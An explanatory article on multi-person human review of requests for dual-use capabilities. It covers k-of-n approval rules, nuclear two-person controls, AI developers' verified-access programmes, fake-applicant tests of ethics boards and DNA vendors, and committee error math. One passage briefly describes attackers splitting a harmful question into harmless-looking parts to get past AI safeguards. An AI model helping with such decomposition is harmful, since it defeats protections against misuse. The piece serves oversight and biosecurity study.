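# Multi-person human review of requests for dangerous information or capabilities

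## What multi-person review is and what it protects against

Multi-person review controls access to *dual-use* information and capabilities, meaning those that can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Several people judge each request, and a rule fixed in advance turns their judgements into a decision. One person's approval is never enough to grant access. Review is difficult mostly because the content of a request often doesn't show which purpose the requester has in mind.

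### One request, from application to decision

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an AI model which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs to know this, and so does someone who wants to alter a virus so that antibodies don't recognise it. Whether the answer does harm depends on who asked and why, and the question alone doesn't show either.

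Suppose a virologist at a university vaccine laboratory asks the question and the developer's model refuses to answer. She applies for unrestricted biology assistance, which makes her the *requester*, the person or organisation asking for access. On the form, she gives her employer, her project, the kind of help she needs and how long she needs it. A member of the developer's staff confirms her identity, calls the university's biosafety office, and puts the form and the results of these checks into a *request file*, on which the reviewers base their decision.

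The file goes to a *panel*, the group of people whose judgements together decide a request. This panel has a biologist, a lawyer and a security specialist. The biologist approves because the questions fit the project, and the lawyer approves too. The security specialist refuses because the laboratory's staff and students share one account. Two approvals are enough under the panel's rule, so the virologist gets access, but because of the objection it is limited to six months and a personal account.

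The panel was using a *k-of-n rule*, under which a request succeeds when at least k of n reviewers approve it. Blocking a request takes n − k + 1 refusals. Here k is 2 and n is 3, so it takes two people either to grant a request or to block it. Any reviewer could veto a request if k equaled n, and any reviewer could grant one alone if k were 1.

A panel can approve a request it should have refused (a *wrongful grant*) or refuse one it should have approved (a *wrongful refusal*). In a hypothetical example, the developer receives 10,000 requests a year for unrestricted biology assistance, 10 of them malicious, and sends 500 to the panel, including all 10. The panel can then make at most 10 wrongful grants and 490 wrongful refusals a year. If it approved everything, it would be right 98% of the time but would stop none of the malicious requests.

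### Acting alone and deciding alone

A review panel judges whether an act should happen at all. People often confuse review with the *two-person rule*, which forbids anyone to carry out a sensitive act alone. That rule also requires a second person, but it governs only how the act is carried out once somebody has decided on it.

The crews of the American Minuteman missiles show the difference well. Two officers staffed each underground launch control centre, and nobody could enter it alone. According to the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missle*, a history of the South Dakota launch sites, a launch would have gone as follows:

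1. At the start of the shift, each officer put a personal padlock on the metal box that held the two launch keys, so that neither could open it without the other.
2. A launch order came over the radio as a coded message. Both officers had to check it against authentication codes and agree that it was genuine.
3. They removed their padlocks, took a key each and strapped themselves into their seats. The deputy armed the missiles.
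4. On the commander's count, both turned their keys at the same moment.

The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* records that the launch switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both keys. Even if two people turned the keys, the missiles would not have launched until a second "vote" arrived from another control centre or an airborne command post.

The present Minuteman III works on the same principle. In *The myth of the big red button*, an article from an Air Force missile base, Wiese explains that a launch takes votes from two separate crews, and that several control centres together can override one that tries to block an authorised launch. A single crew can therefore neither start a launch nor veto one, which is close to a k-of-n rule built into hardware.

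The procedure requires the officers to confirm that the order is genuine and then carry it out, not to consider whether the launch is a good idea. Lewis and Tertrais (2019) explain why in *Pressing the Button*, a comparison of nuclear-armed states, by distinguishing authority, the legal or political right to give the order, from ability, the physical means to set off the weapon. In most nuclear states, the people with authority rank far above those with ability. Several states, including the United States, give authority to one leader, which remains disputed. The two-person rule divides ability among several people, which makes it more likely that the weapons will be used only on a proper order. Authority and ability also have separate codes. An authentication code proves that the person giving the order is entitled to give it, and an enabling code unlocks the missile or warhead.

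The rule offers little protection against a mad order that is properly issued. Lewis and Tertrais mention a submarine captain who indicated that he would go beyond his assigned role and review a peacetime launch order, insisting on confirmation and a justification before obeying. They doubt that one can count on this, since military discipline means that crews would follow the order in the vast majority of cases.

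Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens use both controls, sometimes in the same building. A committee judges whether an experiment should go ahead, and a two-person rule may then require that nobody carries it out alone. In a report published by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2013), a biosecurity advisory board set out how a review committee should work but advised against any federal mandate for the two-person rule. The rule is expensive for small laboratories, and the board feared it could make work less safe, because a scientist who feels she is keeping a colleague waiting may hurry. *European Perspective of 2-Person Rule for Biosafety Level 4 Laboratories* (Ippolito, Nisii and colleagues, 2009) reports that the directors of the highest-containment laboratories in the United States had similarly thought that video monitoring would in some situations do more for safety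 and security than a fellow scientist in the room.

An AI developer also needs some version of both controls. In the virologist's case, the panel has the authority to grant access, but whoever can change the permissions on her account has the ability. If one engineer can make that change alone, the engineer can bypass the panel. Requiring a second person to confirm the change prevents this, provided that person can see what is being changed. In their handbook on secure systems, engineers at Google advise tying such approvals to small, specific actions where possible. Someone approving one narrow action knows much better what she is authorising than someone approving a colleague's membership of a group with broad powers.

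### Four dangers

A panel has to cope with honest mistakes, dishonest insiders, deceptive requesters and coerced reviewers. A second reviewer helps with all of these, but much more with some than with others.

A second reviewer can catch an honest mistake. For example, a tired reviewer may overlook that the project described in the file doesn't need the help requested, and a second may well notice. Google's engineers list preventing mistakes first among the benefits of involving another person. The benefit depends on the second reviewer's competence. The U.S. Air Force's *DAFI 91-101* (2020) requires each member of a two-person team doing nuclear work to know the task's safety requirements and be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". It also forbids pairing two people who have only interim certification. By that standard, a lawyer who countersigns a biologist's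 judgement on a point of virology adds hardly any protection. Requiring both reviewers to approve also means that an honest request fails if either of them misreads it.

Multi-person review is meant to protect against a dishonest insider. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax in the United States, infecting 22 people and killing five. The National Academies' *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) recounts that in July 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a longtime employee of the US Army's infectious disease institute, was responsible. Many of the proposals that followed were for identifying dangerous people before they act, which is hard to do. NIH's advisory board found that psychological assessment had no proven value for predicting an insider threat, and it rejected polygraph tests as scientifically unreliable.

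A second reviewer can protect against a dishonest one even if nobody knows in advance who is dishonest. Under any rule with k of at least 2, a corrupt reviewer has to recruit or fool a colleague, and either course risks exposure. A second person probably helps more against this danger than against the other three, but the protection has limits. In 2013, the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* described the two-person concept as making sure that a lone individual "cannot" perform an unauthorised act. The 2020 version more modestly describes it as minimising and detecting opportunities for one. A panel also reviews only requests. A laboratory employee who already works with a pathogen does not need to request it, so the relevant control in that case is the two-person rule or something like it.

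An outsider who takes over a reviewer's computer is in much the same position as a corrupt reviewer, and a second approver stops him for the same reason. Google's engineers warn that when all the approvers work on the same centrally managed machines, an attacker who can break into one may be able to break into several and supply both approvals.

**A deceptive requester.** Suppose an impostor submitted the virologist's application, using her name and a forged letter from her head of department. If the first reviewer believes the letter, others who read it probably will too. Extra reviewers help only if they bring in information that the requester does not control. Wybitul makes a similar point about AI safety systems, which infer a user's purpose from text that an adversary can easily fabricate. He proposes that they rely on identity checks, institutional affiliations and official certifications.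 The missile crews' authentication codes serve the same purpose, because officers check an order against a secret that an impostor should not have, rather than judging whether it sounds presidential.

A requester can also deceive reviewers with true statements. Wybitul describes attacks in which someone splits a plainly harmful question into mundane ones and asks them separately. Reviewers who see each request on its own would find nothing to object to, and adding more reviewers would not change that.

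**A coerced reviewer.** Someone may threaten a reviewer, but pressure at work is usually milder. Google's engineers give the example of an engineer who does not feel comfortable rejecting a suspicious request because it comes from a manager, or from someone standing over the desk. A second reviewer helps if the same person cannot pressure both. When both reviewers report to the manager who wants the request approved, the second adds almost nothing and may do harm by making the approval look better founded than it is. The engineers advise making sure, before building any such system, that the technology and the social dynamics "allow someone to say no". Otherwise, they consider the system of little value.

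### Where such review exists, and where it stops

Biosafety committees at many American institutions were set up to review work with recombinant DNA, but now also judge the security and dual-use risks of pathogen research. NIH's board wants them to do this in convened meetings with minutes rather than by e-mail. Data access committees for human genetic data decide which scientists may study individual people's records and for what purposes. Custodians of cryptographic keys often apply the two-person rule by dividing control of a key among several holders, but this is review only if the holders must also judge whether a particular use of the key is proper. Some AI developers run trusted-access programmes, which give vetted users capabilities that the developers block for others.

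In all these fields, a panel controls only what people cannot freely get elsewhere. The United States restricts access to a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, though the National Academies point out that many of them may also occur in natural environments. The restrictions still do some good because some laboratories have more than a person could find outdoors. They keep purified strains of the most dangerous pathogens, and their staff may know how to grow them.

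The same applies to information. If the answer to the virologist's question is in a textbook, refusing her delays a vaccine project but barely hinders a malicious requester, who can look it up. A capable model may offer much more than the textbook. Wybitul cites a 2025 study in which leading models had more tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that experts rarely write down, than 94% of expert virologists. Requests for that kind of help justify convening a panel more than requests for published facts do, as long as other suppliers don't offer the same help without a panel. Wybitul also concedes that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of parts that harmless work requires. A panel could then withhold those parts only by refusing the honest requesters who need them.

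## Deciding which requests need a panel and checking who is asking

Few organisations could staff a panel for every request. Suppose the AI developer with 10,000 requests a year has five reviewers spend two hours each on a case. Reviewing the 500 requests it sends to the panel would take 5,000 hours a year, or about three full-time jobs. Reviewing all 10,000 would take 100,000 hours, or nearly 60 jobs, and all but 10 of those requests would be honest.

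The developer therefore needs a cheaper way to sort requests first, but the panel can't stop a malicious request that the sorting misses. The example so far has assumed that all 10 malicious requests reach the panel. If only seven do, and the panel refuses 90% of the malicious requests it sees, the developer stops 63% of all malicious requests (0.7 × 0.9). Adding reviewers could raise this to at most 70%, whereas sorting that caught nine of the 10 would raise it to 81% with the same panel.

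Missed requests are also hard to find afterwards. If the developer fully reviewed 100 of the 9,500 requests that skipped the panel, it would have only about a 3% chance of finding any of the three malicious ones, so finding none would be poor evidence that the sorting works. Sending fabricated requests through the sorting process is a much better test.

### Sorting by what a request would unlock

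The most obvious way to sort requests is by how much harm the requested information or capability could do. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose four risk levels for AI models trained on biological data to make biological predictions or designs. They wrote the framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, after interviewing developers, funders and biosecurity experts.

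How much checking a user needs depends on the model's level and on what the user receives. Some users want the full model, including its weights (the numbers it learns in training and needs to run). Others need only hosted access, in which they send queries to a model that stays on the developer's computers.

| Risk level | Example of a model | Who may have the full model | Who may have hosted access |
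|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Learned from very diverse protein or genetic sequences, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a virus common in gene therapy, and probably works for no other virus | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
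| 4, high | Learned from the genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new laboratory data on what variants do | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the model | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason for access |

To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs a working e-mail address or phone number and a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in such tools. Software can do part of this check. If the user must also have a reason for access, the developer checks her identity more thoroughly, for instance by video call or government document. It also looks for signs that she belongs to the scientific community, such as publications or an employer with a relevant mission. For the full version of a level 4 model, the developer examines the project itself. It may ask for funding documents or evidence of institutional oversight, or contact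 a second person at the institution who knows the plans.

Above the first level, hosted access to a model needs the same check as access to the full model one level down, because a developer who hosts a model can still withdraw access. The developer can monitor how many queries a user sends and what they concern, block some of them and close the account, so a wrongful grant lasts only until somebody notices it. Someone who has downloaded the weights can remove the built-in safeguards, train the model further and pass it on, and the developer can't get it back.

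This argument depends on somebody watching, and Carter and Butchello concede that many of the monitoring methods are underdeveloped. Closing an account also doesn't recover the answers the user already has.

Assigning a model to a level takes judgement too. Carter and Butchello suggest a higher level for models that draw on new experimental data, produce designs unlike those in nature or work across many organisms. They acknowledge that no best practice exists yet and that many developers lack the expertise for a full risk assessment. They also don't specify how many people should decide whether to approve a user. Software and one member of staff could probably handle the lower levels. A panel makes more sense at level 4, where someone has to judge whether a project needs the model.

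A related proposal sorts the data from which models learn. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, define five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from the data:

- BDL-0 is the vast majority of biological data, which stays free of restrictions.
- BDL-1 data could teach a model the general patterns of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms that include animals and plants.
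- BDL-2 data concern traits such as host range and environmental stability, in virus families that could cause pandemics among animals.
- BDL-3 data concern traits such as transmissibility and virulence, in virus families likely to infect people.
- BDL-4 data concern variants that are more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural strains, in families likely to cause human pandemics.

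Controls get stricter with each level. In an outbreak, Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about the pathogen responsible, because sharing such data quickly does so much good then. They call the levels preliminary. The scheme assumes that a model mostly needs data about a trait to predict it, but some models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone. If that approach generalises well, data at the lower levels are more dangerous than their classification implies.

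Both schemes sort by the thing requested, which helps because a requester can invent a purpose but has to name the model or dataset she wants. RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats, instead starts with the researcher's own opinion in its *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a procedure for deciding whether to publish risky findings. Researchers first state whether their project is likely to produce hazardous information, and if they answer no, they can skip the follow-up questions. Most projects pass quickly, and a small subset gets a more intensive review. This may work well among colleagues whose managers read the answers, but it would be a poor way to sort strangers, since a malicious requester would also answer no.

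A request for unrestricted biology assistance is harder to rate for risk than a request for a dataset, because the assistance covers everything from textbook questions to the most dangerous work. The developer has to rate the request by the most dangerous help it would unlock. If the developer offered narrower kinds of help, it could approve many requesters without a panel.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI sort their users

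AI developers have built their most detailed public schemes for cybersecurity, where the same skills serve attackers and defenders. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) relaxes the safeguards that would otherwise block some security work on its Claude models. Its safeguards for biology stay in place for everyone in the programme. By December 2026 it had three tiers:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Most users per organisation | Target for a decision |
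|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks and the development of tools for them | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, though high demand was causing delays |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

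Every applicant must verify their identity and describe their security work. Individuals need a physical government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must supply their legal name, address and registration number, and attest to security controls that are stricter for higher tiers. Red Team Access, for example, requires background checks and devices that the organisation controls. In-house teams applying for that tier must also confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance.

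For Specialized Access, an organisation has to show that it is allowed to test such critical systems and list what it can't accomplish with Red Team Access. Any panel could usefully ask why an option that is easier to get wouldn't be enough, because the requester then has to justify asking for more.

Anthropic has only partly disclosed whether people decide on applications, and how many are involved. It says it reviews every application for Specialized Access in depth with the US government. On its help page, it doesn't give the number of reviewers for any tier or say whether a person reads each application for Defense Access. One employee, a panel or mostly automatic checks could all meet a two-day target. After approval, the programme by default requires human review when software flags a customer's use as possibly dangerous.

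The targets have changed quickly. In an earlier version of the page, from October 2026, Anthropic aimed to send every applicant a decision or a request for more information within seven business days. In a July version, it wrote, "We expect to occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly."

OpenAI's cybersecurity scheme, Daybreak, has two main tiers. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response, and adults can apply for it as individuals. Daybreak Red covers advanced, authorised security assessments and takes applications only from organisations. Even organisations with Red access need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model. OpenAI weighs the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risk and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. It reviews requests before enabling access, and says that "approval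 is not automatic" and that no purchase guarantees it.

For biology, OpenAI takes separate applications for its general models and for GPT-Rosalind, a more capable specialised model. Organisations apply for the general models through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. They need a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose consistent with the institution's mission. The terms also cover controls against dishonest insiders, such as periodic reviews of who has access, and a duty to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the company sponsors access to GPT-Rosalind for trusted developers of biological defences, who can apply from any country, and offers access to selected government partners.

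OpenAI doesn't say on these pages how many people review an application or how long a decision takes, so outsiders can't tell whether either company requires two people to agree before it grants access. The published conditions usefully describe what an applicant must supply, but a single reviewer could still rush through a detailed application.

### What belongs in the request file

Once a request needs a panel, someone has to assemble the request file. It should establish the requester's identity, affiliation, purpose and project plan, and include confirmation from someone other than the requester. Each item covers something different, so strong evidence for one doesn't make up for the absence of another.

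Proof of identity shows that the virologist exists and that she is the person applying. It doesn't show what she intends, but it makes her easier to hold responsible. Proof of affiliation shows that the university employs her. Anthropic advises applicants to link to evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry or the issuer of a certificate, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The name on the evidence must also match the name on the application.

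The applicant gives a purpose, such as "vaccine research", to explain why she wants access, and a project plan to show why the work needs it. The plan would name the virus, the experiments and the questions the ordinary model refuses to answer, so that the biologist on the panel could see whether they fit together.

A precise statement of purpose remains useful after the decision. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes comparing users' activity with their declared purpose, much as banks watch for transactions that don't fit a customer. This requires a declaration more specific than "biological research". Someone developing influenza vaccines may have good reason to generate sequences that resemble viral proteins, but the same sequences from someone who declared an interest in mitochondrial genomes would prompt an escalated review.

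Confirmation from someone else matters most against an impostor, because she can write all the other parts of the request herself. The developer's staff should get the contact details for the university's biosafety office from a source they trust rather than call a number on the form. They should ask about this particular project, because confirming that the virologist works at the university doesn't confirm that the project is real.

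Feldman and colleagues would make such confirmation the normal route. Researchers would apply through their institutions, which would vouch for them, and a developer would accept requests only from institutions on its trusted list. The check would happen where people know the applicant, and the institution would have a reason to be careful, because it could lose access for all its researchers if it repeatedly vouched for people who misused a model. This helps less against a trusted employee. The army institute that employed Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI held responsible for the anthrax letters, could truthfully have confirmed both his job and his expertise.

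The file should also separate what staff have verified from what the requester has claimed. Otherwise a claim can come to look like a fact as the file passes from one person to the next, and all the reviewers may rely on it.

The file should also include the applicant's earlier applications. Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days, which is fair to those it has wrongly refused. But if a panel refuses a malicious request nine times out of ten and judges every application afresh, an impostor who applies three times has a 27% chance of being approved. Reviewers who can see the old applications can ask why an employer or a project has changed.

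### What happened when investigators sent false applications

Two sets of tests show what happens when reviewers don't check such claims. Between January 2008 and March 2009, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ethics boards that approve medical experiments on people. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how GAO investigators invented a company, a researcher and a device to help women heal after surgery. They sent a proposal for the device to three commercial boards, with a false CV and medical licence.

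One board voted 7–0 to approve it, after asking for little more than a simpler consent form. Its minutes describe the device as "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely claimed that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared the device for sale, and the board took this as a reason not to require a risk assessment. Nobody had checked the claim on which the approval depended, although a search of the FDA's online database would have turned up no such clearance.

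The other two boards turned the proposal down. One had asked for the results of animal tests that the proposal mentioned, and the other for a diagram that the surgeon would use. The investigators couldn't answer either request convincingly. A member of one board later called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

But none of the three boards questioned the CV or the licence. The two stricter boards caught a bad proposal without discovering that the applicant didn't exist, so a better proposal from the same invented company might have passed. Asking the state authority about the licence would probably have exposed the researcher. All the boards had dealt with the investigators by e-mail or fax, and Kutz notes that a phone call, a meeting or a site visit would have revealed that they had no expertise and no facility.

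GAO chose boards that required relatively little initial paperwork, and three boards are too few to estimate how often boards fail, but the test shows that a board can unanimously make the wrong decision.

In a related test, the investigators obtained an official assurance number for their company from the Department of Health and Human Services. Researchers need one to receive federal money for studies on people. The department had three employees to handle about 300 such applications and 300 ethics board registrations a month, and it didn't check whether the information in them was true. Even so, representatives of one of the boards that rejected the device said that the number gave the company credibility. Before a panel relies on an entry in an official register, it should find out how, if at all, the entry was checked.

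The second set of tests concerned companies that make DNA to order. Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026), in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, report that they ordered DNA related to the 1918 influenza virus or the toxin ricin from 38 companies. The University of Nebraska Medical Center carried an account that dates the test to October 2023. The FBI had approved it, according to Esvelt (2024) in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*. The buyer used a false name, had no background in influenza research and pretended to be employed by an organisation that does no laboratory work.

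Of the 38 companies, 36 shipped DNA. Only one of these asked for authorisation from a third party. It asked because of the ricin, and sent the influenza DNA without comment. Several weeks after law enforcement was due to discuss the results with the companies, the researchers ordered again from eight of the American ones. All eight shipped, and none verified the buyer's identity or asked for authorisation.

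Everything the companies sent was legal to sell, but US guidance advised them to contact the biosafety officer at the buyer's institution if they found a sequence of concern, and to confirm that the research needed it. If they had called the organisation's published number, they would probably have learned that it had no laboratory. For most companies, Edison and colleagues can't tell whether the screening failed or whether staff noticed the sequence and shipped it anyway. Several companies told them afterwards that they had noticed it, but shipped because the DNA was legal and they would lose customers to less careful competitors if they held up such orders.

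The industry's trade group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, called the test misleading. It said that its members had screened correctly and that the companies knew the orders were connected with prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. If the companies did know this, the test overstates how easily a stranger would succeed. But a connection with a famous laboratory doesn't show that anyone there has approved an order, and the guidance called for confirmation of the research need. The group's defence also doesn't cover the eight companies in the follow-up, which weren't members.

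Edison and colleagues want governments to register buyers of such DNA and let companies verify the registration instantly. That would remove most of the delay, and if every company had to check, a careful one would no longer lose customers by doing so.

### Granting less than the requester asked for

Even when a file has been checked well, a panel may have doubts that don't justify refusal. It can then grant less than the applicant requested, as the virologist's panel did when it limited her access to six months and a personal account.

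Time limits are the simplest restriction. They ensure that someone reviews the case again and that access doesn't outlast the project or the job. But a six-month limit offers little protection if one afternoon of access is enough to do harm, because the requester keeps whatever they have learned.

A panel can also restrict who uses the access and for what. Organisations with Red Team or Specialized Access may add only members of the team named in the application, and Anthropic by default limits the programme to security work on the organisation's own systems. If an applicant for a higher tier already qualifies for a lower one, Anthropic grants the lower tier while it reviews the request for the higher one. This lets an honest applicant start some of the work at once and puts less pressure on the reviewers to hurry.

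Under supervised use, the developer also keeps records of what the user asks, and software flags anything that doesn't fit the declared purpose. Under Feldman and colleagues' proposal, the developer could hold back a flagged answer until someone had reviewed it, and only a person could decide to suspend or revoke access.

The strictest arrangement gives the requester results but not the underlying data. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend *trusted research environments*, secure computing systems that health researchers already use for patient records. An approved researcher submits her analysis, the system runs it on the data, and only results that pass a risk check can leave. If she trains an AI model there on the most hazardous data, its weights must also stay inside. These systems have worked well in health research, but they have not yet been used for large-scale AI training.

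Anthropic permits something similar for security firms that have a separate approval. The firm's staff use Claude on a customer's systems, and the customer receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. In biology, the virologist could submit a list of questions, and a specialist at the developer could read the answers before passing them on. This would take much more staff time per question than an open account, so it suits a project with a dozen difficult questions better than one with thousands. It also fails if the answer itself is dangerous.

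Granting more limited access is reasonable only if it removes the cause of the doubt. The security specialist objected to a shared account, and a personal account solves that problem. If he had doubted that the virologist was who she claimed to be, neither a personal account nor a six-month limit would have helped. Reviewers who disagree may be tempted to compromise on limited access, which is still a wrongful grant if the requester is malicious.

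### Fairness to newer and poorer institutions

Most of these checks are easier to pass for someone at a famous university than for someone at a new institute or a small company. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that measures of legitimacy often favour established, well-resourced institutions over others, particularly those in the Global South. An honest, competent researcher may have no institutional e-mail address, few publications and an employer with a minimal website.

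Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced capabilities, and that access to models has become a competitive advantage. OpenAI is interested in how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely, which probably favours organisations that are already large.

Carter and Butchello reply partly by making the criteria flexible. Applicants can show membership of a relevant group instead of an institutional address, and can give a reasonable explanation for having no publications. One of their interviewees wanted a person rather than software to judge such cases. They also argue that hosting a model widens access. Someone who downloads a model still needs powerful computers and the skill to run it, whereas someone using a hosted model may need only an internet connection.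 Hosting also calls for lighter checks, so it lets in people who couldn't pass the stricter ones.

The argument about hosting is strong for low- and medium-risk models. It is weaker at level 4, where even hosted access requires a confirmed identity and a link to the scientific community. Level 4 requests are also the ones a panel is most likely to see. Flexible criteria carry a risk too, because an impostor can also give a reasonable explanation. Reviewers should therefore follow up on an explanation with another check instead of accepting it in place of one.

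Feldman and colleagues suggest that an institution could sponsor an outsider, vet her project and answer for her conduct. This helps independent researchers with good connections, but probably does little for those who know nobody at a trusted institution. Anthropic offers small security firms without the usual accreditations another way to qualify for Red Team Access, even if they are little known. They can submit a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, details of two testers with recognised certificates and evidence of recent work. The registration requirement still excludes newer firms.

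Better paperwork can't solve every problem of this kind. In the October version of its page, Anthropic said it also considered an organisation's legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over access. Governments may also exclude people by nationality. In June 2026, the White House ordered a ban on foreign nationals using two Anthropic models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

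A developer can at least find out which honest requesters its checks burden most. Suppose that 90 of the 490 honest requests before the panel come from little-known institutions, and that the panel wrongly refuses 30% of these but only 5% of the other 400. It would then wrongly refuse 27 of the 90 and 20 of the 400. The overall rate of just under 10% would not show that less than a fifth of the honest requests account for more than half of the wrongful refusals. Spending an extra hour verifying each of the 90 would add 90 hours a year to the 5,000 that the panel already takes.

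## How many reviewers and how many approvals

The developer has to decide how many reviewers a panel needs and how many of them must approve a request. A stricter rule stops more malicious requests but turns away more honest requesters. The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out how both errors depend on these two numbers. They were thinking of companies choosing among projects, but their model fits a review panel well.

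### How the rule changes both errors

Suppose that n reviewers judge a request separately and each approves it with probability p. The chance that at least k of them approve it is:

h = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over every j from k to n

Here j is the number of approvals, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n. The rest of the expression is the chance that one particular group of j approves while everyone else refuses. Reviewers should approve legitimate requests more often than malicious ones, so p has two values, p1 for a legitimate request and p2 for a malicious one. The corresponding chances that the panel grants the request are h1 and h2.

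In the running example, each reviewer approves 90% of legitimate requests and 10% of malicious ones. Under a 2-of-3 rule, a request succeeds if at least two of the three reviewers approve it. For a legitimate request, the chance that all three approve is 72.9% (0.9³). The chance that exactly two approve is 24.3%, because there are three possible pairs, each with a chance of 8.1% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1). A legitimate request therefore has a 97.2% chance of success. The same calculation gives 2.8% for a malicious request.

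The table applies the formula to the 490 legitimate and 10 malicious requests that reach the panel each year.

| Rule | Legitimate requests granted | Malicious requests granted | Wrongful refusals a year | Wrongful grants a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 10% | 49 | 1 |
| 2-of-2 | 81% | 1% | 93 | 0.1 |
| 2-of-3 | 97.2% | 2.8% | 14 | 0.28 |
| 3-of-3 | 72.9% | 0.1% | 133 | 0.01 |
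| 4-of-5 | 91.9% | 0.046% | 40 | 0.0046 |
| 5-of-5 | 59% | 0.001% | 201 | 0.0001 |

Adding a reviewer without requiring another approval makes a panel more lenient, as in going from 2-of-2 to 2-of-3. Requiring another approval from the same number of reviewers makes it stricter. Doing both can reduce wrongful grants and wrongful refusals at the same time. A 4-of-5 panel makes fewer of each than a single reviewer, a 2-of-2 panel or a 3-of-3 panel.

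These figures assume that the reviewers' errors are independent, so that one reviewer's mistake doesn't make a colleague's more likely. On that assumption, the 4-of-5 panel would wrongly grant a request about once in 217 years, which is implausibly rare. If each member of the ethics board that voted 7–0 for an invented medical device had independently had a 10% chance of approving it, the probability of that vote would have been one in 10 million. A shared error, such as trusting the same false claim, is a much more likely explanation. The figures are useful for comparing rules, but they are much too optimistic as forecasts.

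### How much worse is a wrongful grant?

To choose between the rules, the developer has to decide how many wrongful refusals it would accept to avoid one wrongful grant. Sah and Stiglitz compare rules by the value of h1 − βh2, where β weighs the harm and frequency of bad requests:

β = (1 − α) × z2 ÷ (α × z1)

In this formula, α is the share of requests that are legitimate, z1 is the benefit of granting a legitimate one, and z2 is the harm done by granting a malicious one. A perfect panel would score 1, and one that refused every request would score 0.

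In the example, α is 0.98 because 2% of the panel's cases are malicious. Refusing a legitimate request loses the benefit z1. If the loss from a wrongful grant is 5,000 times as large, β is 0.02 × 5,000 ÷ 0.98, or about 102.

With that β, the 4-of-5 rule scores 0.87, the best in the table. The 3-of-3 rule scores 0.63 and the 5-of-5 rule 0.59. The 2-of-2 and 2-of-3 rules score −0.21 and −1.89, so the developer would do better to refuse everybody than to use either. The virologist's panel used a 2-of-3 rule, which would have been far too lenient if its reviewers were no better than these and a wrongful grant were this harmful.

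Four approvals out of five are enough to grant a request, and three are not, because of how each vote changes the odds that the request is legitimate. Before review, those odds are 49 to 1. A reviewer is nine times as likely to approve a legitimate request as a malicious one, so each approval multiplies the odds by nine. Each refusal divides them by nine. The odds are 441 to 1 after three approvals and two refusals, and 35,721 to 1 after four approvals and one refusal. If wrongly granting a request does 5,000 times as much harm as wrongly refusing one, granting is worthwhile only when the odds are better than 5,000 to 1.

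Nobody can measure the 5,000 figure, but the developer needs only a rough estimate. For five reviewers of this quality, 4-of-5 is the best rule whenever a wrongful grant is between 441 and 35,721 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. Below that range 3-of-5 is best, and above it 5-of-5 is best.

The quality of the reviewers matters more. If each approved only 80% of legitimate requests and 20% of malicious ones, 4-of-5 would score 0.05, barely better than refusing every request. The best rule for five such reviewers would be 5-of-5, which would refuse two-thirds of legitimate requests. A developer should therefore estimate how often its reviewers are wrong before choosing a rule.

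Sah and Stiglitz also assume that all members are equally good at judging the same question. A panel with a biologist, a lawyer and a security specialist doesn't fit that assumption, and simple counting would let the lawyer's approval make up for the biologist's refusal on a point of biology. They suggest one way round this, which is to divide the committee into subcommittees, each with its own threshold, and require every subcommittee to approve a project. For example, the developer could require approval from two of three biologists and two of three security specialists. For a given set of circumstances, the best such arrangement is at least as good as simple counting. Sah and Stiglitz suspect that simple rules are nevertheless common because they still work tolerably when circumstances change.

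### When another reviewer is worth the cost

The developer could keep adding reviewers and raising the approval threshold until the panel made almost no errors, but larger panels take more time. Five reviewers need 5,000 hours a year, compared with 3,000 for three.

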